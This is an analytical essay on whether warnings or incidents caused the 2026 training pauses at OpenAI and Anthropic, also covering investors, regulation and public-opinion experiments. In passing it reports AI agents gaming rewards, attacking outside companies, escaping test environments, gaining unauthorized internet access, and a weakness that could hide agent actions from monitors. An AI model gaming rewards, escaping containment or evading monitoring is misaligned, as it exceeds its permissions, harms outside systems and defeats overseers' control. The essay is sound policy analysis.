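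The warnings of 2025 do not help explain the rewrite. Anthropic loosened its policy five months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and four months after the call to prohibit superintelligence. A company responding to either should have tightened it. More capable models explain the timing better. They led Anthropic to switch on its stricter protections in 2025, and in 2026 they brought it close to having to act on promises that it no longer thought it could keep.

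In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It had revised the policy three more times by July (Anthropic, 2026). In November, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, it stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

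## The slowdowns of 2026 and what caused them

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause for six months, and none did. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training twice and gave safety as the reason. But there were also many warnings and security incidents that year, often from the same two companies, so we need the exact order of events to work out what caused the delays.

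| Date in 2026 | Warning or statement | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview |
| April | Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI discovered and disclosed its agents' attack on outside companies | OpenAI stopped some research runs at once |
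| July 28 | More than 1,100 lab employees asked for the means to slow down | – |
| Late July and August | Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported further incidents | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some for several weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI disclosed that a coming model might be critically dangerous at hacking | OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold |
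| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | – |
| September 12 | Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed | – |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI disclosed another escape | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models |
| November 30 | Amodei published a second essay | Anthropic had put off pretraining from November until at least January |

### What Anthropic did in the spring

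Anthropic had slowed parts of its work before the July incidents. Most of these slowdowns affected reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining when a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. In February the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze all changes to the practice tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than a tenth of them.

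Early that April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining to safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Anthropic's reason was that its own model, Mythos, had become good enough that well-funded attackers might try to steal it, and it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses.

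The reassignment of the 150 engineers began three months before the July incidents, and most of the teams had met their security goals by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the reassignment alongside the August pause, so a reader could mistake it for a response to the incidents.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which led Ding to model how warnings can accelerate rivals. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI may have hurried to catch up in those four months. But Amodei has written that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI would probably have reached that level at about that time anyway. Only OpenAI's training plans from before April could show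 whether the disclosure sped it up.

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on July 20. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When the company published this account on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

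OpenAI gave two reasons, the July incident and the evidence about Astra. "Critical" is a threshold in the company's safety framework, and it gave OpenAI's staff an agreed reason to demand stricter security for Astra. Older warnings may have had an indirect influence if they encouraged governments to press the labs for such thresholds. But a company whose agents had just attacked other firms might well have done the same without a written rule.

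Some people in the industry credited the slowdowns to the employees' statement of July 28. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon: "Pacing the frontier success story?" Roon had signed the statement himself, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's first pause came about a week before the statement, which counts against his suggestion for that pause at least. Nolan also reports that the wave of incidents prompted the statement, so the statement and the pauses had a common cause.

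The statement could still have affected the decision to keep the largest run on hold into late August, and it clearly affected how the companies described their actions. OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of its announcement. A lab that announced a delay in August could also point to more than a thousand colleagues across the industry, including its own chief scientist, who had asked for the ability to slow down. That probably made the announcement less embarrassing, but the lab might have delayed the run even without the statement.

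Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in his comment on it that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within five weeks, two companies had disclosed that they had unilaterally stopped part of their training, though, as he predicted, neither stopped altogether.

Anthropic's pause followed incidents involving its own models. On July 30 it reported that they had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three tests, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another case. Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed most of them by August 31.

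In its account of August 31, Anthropic says it found the three incidents in an investigation prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of similar cases. This is the best-documented case in which one company's public warning changed what another did. It also counts against the main worry about Anthropic's position as a competitor, which was that it would treat bad news from a rival as a chance to pull ahead. But OpenAI's disclosure described a specific failure that other labs could check for in their own systems, and a general forecast of catastrophe gives engineers nothing so definite to look for.

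Meta offers a rough comparison. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta had also reported models escaping a test environment, and its chief AI scientist had signed the employees' statement. But every training delay made public in 2026 was at OpenAI or Anthropic, so an incident and a sympathetic chief scientist were apparently not enough to make Meta announce a pause. Its incident may have been less serious, or it may have paused some work without announcing it.

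*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays internet users' doubts about OpenAI's reasons for its pause. Some thought the pause was fashionable marketing. One wondered whether labs would start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders couldn't tell whether that was the real reason.

OpenAI seems unlikely to have announced a delay to future models to distract from bad financial news. Its revenue had grown 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic. A delay would be an odd way to reassure investors who want faster growth. OpenAI also described specific burdens that would be strange to invent, such as new monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the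 work it monitored.

The pause had little visible effect on customers. Altman said in August that he still expected to release a new model soon and that the holds would affect later ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing that many Astra workloads were still on hold.

### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

Several people at the labs spoke or acted within a few days of one another in early September. On September 7 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on whether to keep training much smarter models quickly. Pachocki thought the best argument for doing so was that people would need powerful AI to protect them from other AI. But he called it absurd to race "at all costs" once one understood the stakes.

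Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the next day. By September 11 Altman had told an all-hands meeting at OpenAI that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the change of tone to viral warnings by former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about agents. This is Siddiqui's interpretation, and Altman did not confirm which of these had influenced him.

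Siddiqui also mentions a shortage of computing power. So many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A lab that short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the training chips to serve paying customers. The shortage might also explain why Altman wanted other labs to pause, since a lab forced to slow down has an interest in its competitors slowing down too.

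Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned from Amodei's company, Anthropic. Anthropic had already promised on August 31 to "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing, so it had planned some such statement before the resignation. Coxon may still have influenced the essay's date or tone.

Amodei said he had changed his mind because of the pace of AI progress and OpenAI's July incident. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he said, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In the July incident, as he described it, agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also wrote that every lab should act as if the incident had happened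 to it.

Neither reason was a book, a forecast or an open letter. Amodei rejected the best-known earlier request for a slowdown outright, writing that slowing down had made little sense in 2023. He said the question then was "what would you do with the extra time", because the models were so weak that studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

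The earlier warnings may still have affected how Amodei interpreted the evidence, even if they had not persuaded him to slow down before it arrived. He had known the arguments of Bostrom and others for years before anyone could observe such behavior in a real system. A manager unfamiliar with those arguments might have read the July report as an ordinary security failure and asked for better security, but Amodei saw it as a small version of a catastrophe.

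Anthropic may also have been moving toward this position before July. When it endorsed the employees' statement, it cited its own research on recursive self-improvement from the previous month, which it said pointed to the need for tools to pace the frontier. That fits Amodei's first reason better than his second.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits, and the United States would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The essay's immediate result was therefore a promise to allow inspection, with no slowdown in development.

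Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. In an assurance game, where each lab would hold back if it expected the others to, such agreement should make a slowdown much easier, but none of them named a date, an amount or a penalty. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards while insisting that pacing did not mean stopping. Amodei added that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Because of this legal obstacle, even lab heads who trusted one another completely could not simply have agreed on a speed.

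### OpenAI's eleven days

Eight days later, on September 20, an OpenAI agent in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume only after it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own systems again to look for further weaknesses.

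Of the year's slowdowns, this pause has the clearest cause. OpenAI stopped the run in response to a specific event, and its conditions for restarting concerned the same fault. The recent agreement between the lab heads might help explain why the pause became so broad, since Altman would have looked foolish continuing to race eight days after endorsing restraint. But OpenAI had also paused broadly in July, before that agreement.

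Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judged the first pause more harshly. OpenAI had announced stronger controls on August 18, and an agent got past them a month later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that pacing meant labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that took. By her test, the length of the August pause mattered less than whether the controls worked when it ended, and they did not work well enough.

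The public could not follow the second pause as it happened. OpenAI disclosed it on September 25, five days after the incident. Training resumed on October 1, but the company did not announce this until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The full pause lasted at most the eleven days between the incident and the resumption, because OpenAI stopped only one run at first. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed.

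### A delay that followed no incident

Anthropic's November delay differs from all of these because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage.

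Anthropic's delay of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model until January is the year's strongest candidate for a slowdown caused by argument alone. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable. The delay was apparently a reversal. In February, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost.

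Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the November delay is true only of the immediate trigger. In September he had named OpenAI's July incident as one of two things that convinced him the industry should slow down, and the delay put that belief into practice. The July incident could therefore have caused the delay indirectly, by changing his mind. His other reason, faster AI self-improvement, came at least partly from what he could see inside his own company. Public warnings may have shaped his thinking, but the delay is weaker evidence of their influence than his denial of an incident first suggests.

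The delay also resembles what Anthropic did in April, when it moved people from research to security because a new model was worth stealing. It would have had reason to do this again before training a stronger model, regardless of what anyone had said publicly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting the weights, since a competitor who stole them would get the model without paying to develop it.

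A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested a more mundane explanation. Labs alternate between pretraining a model and refining it, so if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation, it might have spent those six weeks refining it anyway. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool, so the chips need not have been idle. Amodei said the start had moved from November to January, which implies an earlier plan, but Anthropic has not published one. Another commenter replied that a false claim would be risky, because so many employees would know it was false and one would probably expose it.

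Politics is another possible explanation, at least for the announcement. The midterm elections had taken place that month, control of Congress was about to change, and demands for new restrictions on AI were growing (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Much of Amodei's essay was a proposal for legislation. Later the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. The timing of the two essays, weeks before a new Congress, suggests that the companies had legislators in mind.

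A company can lobby without delaying anything, though, and lawmakers had not asked for this delay. At most, Anthropic may have hoped that bearing some of the cost first would make it more convincing. If its internal records show that it had already chosen January when the election took place, the political explanation for the delay becomes much weaker.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could have influenced the decision in either direction. A serious accident just before the sale would be disastrous, which gave the company a selfish reason for caution. But Axios reported in August that some investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of doom, and they were unlikely to welcome a later model. The share sale therefore explains a general fear of accidents better than it explains this delay.

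All of these explanations can be partly true. The July incident and the speed of Anthropic's own progress are the most likely main causes, because Amodei named both in September, when he had no delay to justify. The elections probably affected how and when he announced the delay. There is no comparable evidence that any outsider's public warning caused it.

Amodei still rejected a full stop in the November essay, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". One commenter reconstructed the reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance if a less careful lab does. Stopping alone would cut the chance from 80 percent to 60. A short delay with a one-in-ten risk of losing the lead would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success under Anthropic's lead by more than about 2 percentage points. Someone with these beliefs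 could therefore support a six-week delay and oppose an indefinite pause. The reasoning also depends on Anthropic's opinion that it is the more careful lab, which its rivals might dispute.

### How much time the delays bought

Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, and OpenAI released its own, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the middle of the month. The pretraining delay could not have affected either release, because it applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. But Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models that month, as Eadicicco reported.

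METR's figures give a rough way to convert a delay into lost progress. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On November 20 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(1.4/3.6), or about 1.3, in six weeks (about 1.4 months). If Anthropic's delay carried through in full, a model that would have had a 26-hour horizon on a given date would instead have had one of about 20 hours.

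| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon forgone, if the delay carries through in full |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | 2 weeks | 9% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days at most | 7% |
| Anthropic, November to January | 6 weeks at least | 30% |
| The "extra year" Amodei hoped for in September | 12 months | A factor of 10 |

Thirty percent is a real sacrifice for one company, but it barely changes the overall trend. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and with one six-week delay they would still grow nearly eightfold. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but it would take almost nine six-week delays to gain one year.

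The delay may also set the frontier back by less than its full length. Researchers can improve a model in other ways while they wait to pretrain its successor, and can use the time to plan a more efficient run. Rivals also keep working, so if the leader waits for longer than its lead, another lab takes over. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead of everyone else, its six-week delay would set the frontier back by only three weeks, which at METR's rate is about 14 percent of growth. If it were level with a rival that carried on, the frontier would not slow at all.

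OpenAI's two pauses change this calculation a little, because the lab best placed to overtake Anthropic also lost some time. The two companies did not coordinate their delays. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI announced no matching delay, despite Hassabis's and Musk's agreement with Amodei in September.

Amodei estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed, and Anthropic's decision did not oblige them to slow down. But better security might preserve some of the lead, because a Chinese lab that stole the model weights could close the gap immediately. One commenter thought the American labs also had time to wait because they had made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones. The third step of Amodei's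 plan, an agreement with China, was still mostly a hope. He praised a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, but it did not limit how fast either country could develop AI.

Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement.

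A fixed wait slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. If each generation of models takes 300 days to produce the next, adding 14 days lengthens the cycle by less than 5 percent. If AI eventually cut the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it. A lab that followed the rule could not complete more than 26 cycles a year, however fast its models became. So the rule slows Anthropic only a little now and would restrain it most in the situation that the warnings describe. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and could drop the rule just when it began to slow the company substantially.

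### The skeptics, and what evaluators could check

Critics complain that the slowdowns were small and voluntary. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios in August that humans would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the August pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. A company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it chooses, as Anthropic had shown in February by abandoning an earlier promise.

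By August, several people who had led OpenAI's safety work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. This did not help the company's case, because a pause gives a lab time but the lab still needs people who can use that time well.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's delay. Amodei says he promotes the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which encourages rivals to do the same, even though Amodei admits a lab can set an example without being in the lead. Recruits might also praise a practice just to please their new employer.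 Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth encouraging rivals to race.

Defenders of the delays can reply that small steps that involve sacrifice are more informative than anything the labs did in response to earlier appeals. In 2023 the lab heads signed a one-sentence statement about extinction and kept training models. In 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run, and Anthropic postponed a model when competitors were only months behind. Axios said OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Without any slowdowns, nobody would know whether labs could slow down without losing staff or customers.

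The strength of this reply depends on whether the delays were genuine, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts. In October, after a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters noted that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

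Embedded evaluators could verify more. Anthropic says it has begun working with some, and Amodei wants them to inspect training as well as finished models. With access to computing logs, they could check whether any large pretraining run began before January and what the chips were used for in the meantime. They could check whether the 100 employees changed jobs and how long they stayed in the new ones. They could also test the 14-day rule by comparing the date each new model finished training with the date researchers first used it to improve its successors.

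A dated training schedule would be the most useful document. If one from early autumn shows that Anthropic intended to start pretraining in November, and had the chips and data ready, then the delay changed its plans. If the schedule always allowed for a January start, the company gave a safety reason for something it was going to do anyway. Minutes of the meeting that moved the date might show who argued for the change and what evidence they used. Evaluators who saw only the logs could confirm that Anthropic waited, but not why.

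## Effects through investors, the public and legislators

The slowdowns of 2026 mostly followed what the labs saw in their own models. A warning can also affect a lab through investors, who decide how fast it can grow, and legislators, who decide what it may do. A warning that makes a senator want to restrain a lab could also make a fund manager want to buy its shares.

### Whether talk of danger attracts capital

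Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He aimed it at critics who believe a company's boasts about its technology and merely describe the consequences as frightening. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the term to insiders, including Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who publicly backed Coxon's warning. On this view, warning that AI could kill everyone also makes it sound worth an enormous investment.

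Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same argument and notes that the pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI. But his research suggests that the companies approach ordinary customers differently. In more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction helps the companies at all, it is more likely to attract investors than customers.

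The labs also accuse one another of using fear as marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made this charge on a podcast after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Altman was criticizing a competitor's product, and he had made alarming statements himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes him writing that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". By August, OpenAI was warning that its own model Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. The Mythos disclosure may have been good advertising, but OpenAI took a similar danger seriously enough to delay training.

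Suspicion grew as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares. By early June 2026, both had filed preliminary applications and were also discussing ways to slow the whole industry. Gary Marcus said in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* that this talk looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash.

Some analysts think the warnings help AI companies. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. An analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P said that whether a company might end civilization did not really come up in his meetings. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of another firm, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the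 value of the security company CrowdStrike.

An investor can believe a warning and still want to buy. As a simplified example, suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will transform the economy and make a share worth $1,000, and expects the share to be worthless otherwise. She should pay up to $100. After reading a warning, she thinks the chance is 20 percent, but that a transformation would carry a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. If she treats extinction only as the loss of her money, the share is now worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $180. Its value would fall below $100 only if she came to believe that the risk of extinction was above 50 percent.

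Politics could reverse the result. If the same warning led her to expect that the government would take half the profits, the share would be worth only $90. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some of his peers fear a similar loss, in which the White House takes a stake in the company and dilutes theirs. That may be one reason some investors had asked Amodei to tone down his talk of doom. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, the one document written specifically for buyers, which is another reason to doubt that talk of doom helps sell shares.

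No study has shown that warnings of catastrophe raised AI funding or share prices. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that they did. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in rejecting the claim that warnings attract investment, but critics who make that claim have not produced a comparison that separates the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT either.

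The closest study of share prices is *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of four kinds of risk news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each measure, Shen estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the news, then tested whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

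Only news about misinformation reliably affected returns. The shares most sensitive to it outperformed the least sensitive by about half a percentage point a month, after adjustment for other known sources of risk. The measure of this news peaked mainly when newspapers covered the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so Shen thinks it tracks how clear AI policy is. This suggests that investors care about rules. But Shen got no measure from the articles for failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to loss of control, so the study doesn't test whether warnings of catastrophe move prices.

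A direct test of how investors react would compare AI companies' share prices with the rest of the market in the hours after a major warning. This was impossible for OpenAI and Anthropic for most of the period because their shares did not trade publicly. Researchers could have used suppliers such as Nvidia instead, but the effect of a warning like the pause letter would be hard to separate from the effect of GPT-4, the model that prompted it. The best evidence that warnings attracted money is Jaan Tallinn's early investments, which were tiny compared with later investments in the industry.

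### Sincere warnings can also sell

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander replies to people who think AI companies invented the danger. He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, including most of the academics in the AI Impacts survey, and that Amodei and others gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he is not worried. If a stake in AI reliably made people predict extinction, LeCun should be predicting it too.

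This is a strong reply to the charge of invention. It is also hard to describe Coxon as promoting Anthropic, since he told Axios that he had left the company two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The company's opponents also used his warning against it. David Sacks, who leads President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, demanded that Anthropic delay its share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

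But people can believe what they say and still profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders sincerely believe superintelligence could end humanity, though he thinks they are wrong. He says their warnings still set off another cycle of marketing hype. Jacobin also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. Alexander's evidence about motives does not rebut this version of the charge, because the investor in the example above would pay $180 whether or not the person who warned her was sincere.

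Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. This supports Alexander's side, since AI executives who warn the public are behaving unusually. But an AI model's danger, unlike a cigarette's, can add to its appeal because it is partly evidence of the model's ability. An AI company therefore has less to lose by warning people, and possibly something to gain.

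Investors may also have selected for worried leaders without meaning to. To raise billions of dollars, a founder has to convince investors that AI will be extremely powerful, and someone who believes this is more likely than a skeptic to think AI could be very dangerous. The leaders of the best-funded labs might therefore be worried about AI even if no investor liked hearing about extinction and no leader ever used the risk to raise money.

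### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

The charge of regulatory capture also has two versions. In the cynical one, labs talk about catastrophe to get governments to ban or burden their competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this, and LeCun has made similar arguments. In the milder one, the labs' leaders want protection from a real danger but propose the rules that suit them best.

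OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, which is evidence against the idea that the labs were using fear to get regulation. The bill applied only to developers of the most expensive models, and would have required them to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that could also be dangerous.

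The labs have also disagreed with one another. OpenAI has called for an international AI authority modeled on the UN's nuclear watchdog since 2023, but it opposed the California bill in 2024. In April 2026, a Fortune headline called Illinois the "latest battleground" between OpenAI and Anthropic, as the state considered who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund a political group that opposes strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports them. These divisions make a joint plot unlikely, though a single company could still be seeking an advantage.

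*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a milder charge that is harder to dismiss. It accepts that Amodei is sincere but complains that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require every lab to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. But the rule would also be good policy if the practices work, so the advantage to Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is bad. A better test of the company's motives is whether it supports rules that would force it to do something new.

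Karpf also doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside each lab would stay independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. An evaluator who has the same skills as the Anthropic engineers beside her but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders pay enough to prevent this, she will depend on the people she is supposed to check. A law could fix part of the problem by giving evaluators public funding and legal powers. Karpf has little faith that the current US administration will write one, so he puts more hope in local fights against data centers.

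### What experiments on the public have found

Another common complaint is that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointing out that militaries already use AI to kill people.

The best experimental test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI escaping control or causing catastrophe. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.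 Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

The table shows how people who read about existential risk differed from the control group. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the stories had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

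| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | February 2024 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | June 2024 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | June 2024 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | February 2024 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
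| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | June 2024 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May 2024 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | June 2024 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May 2024 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | June 2024 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The stories made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of its range. The only sign that they distracted readers from present harms came in May, when readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower. The larger June experiment did not find this effect, and in February the stories even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. In every group, people considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

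These experiments are good evidence that readers who worry about extinction don't stop worrying about bias. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they leave open whether talk of existential risk affects what governments fund and regulate. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, even if its members can worry about both. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

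Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on perceptions of risk. A quarter-point increase in worry does not necessarily lead people to write to legislators. Participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the study doesn't show how long the increase lasted.

A longer and more personal appeal can have a larger effect. At the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and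 a fifth lowered them. The study had no comparison group and the audience had chosen to come, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. But it does suggest that warnings of this kind work best on newcomers, so they may have less effect on lab leaders, who already know the subject.

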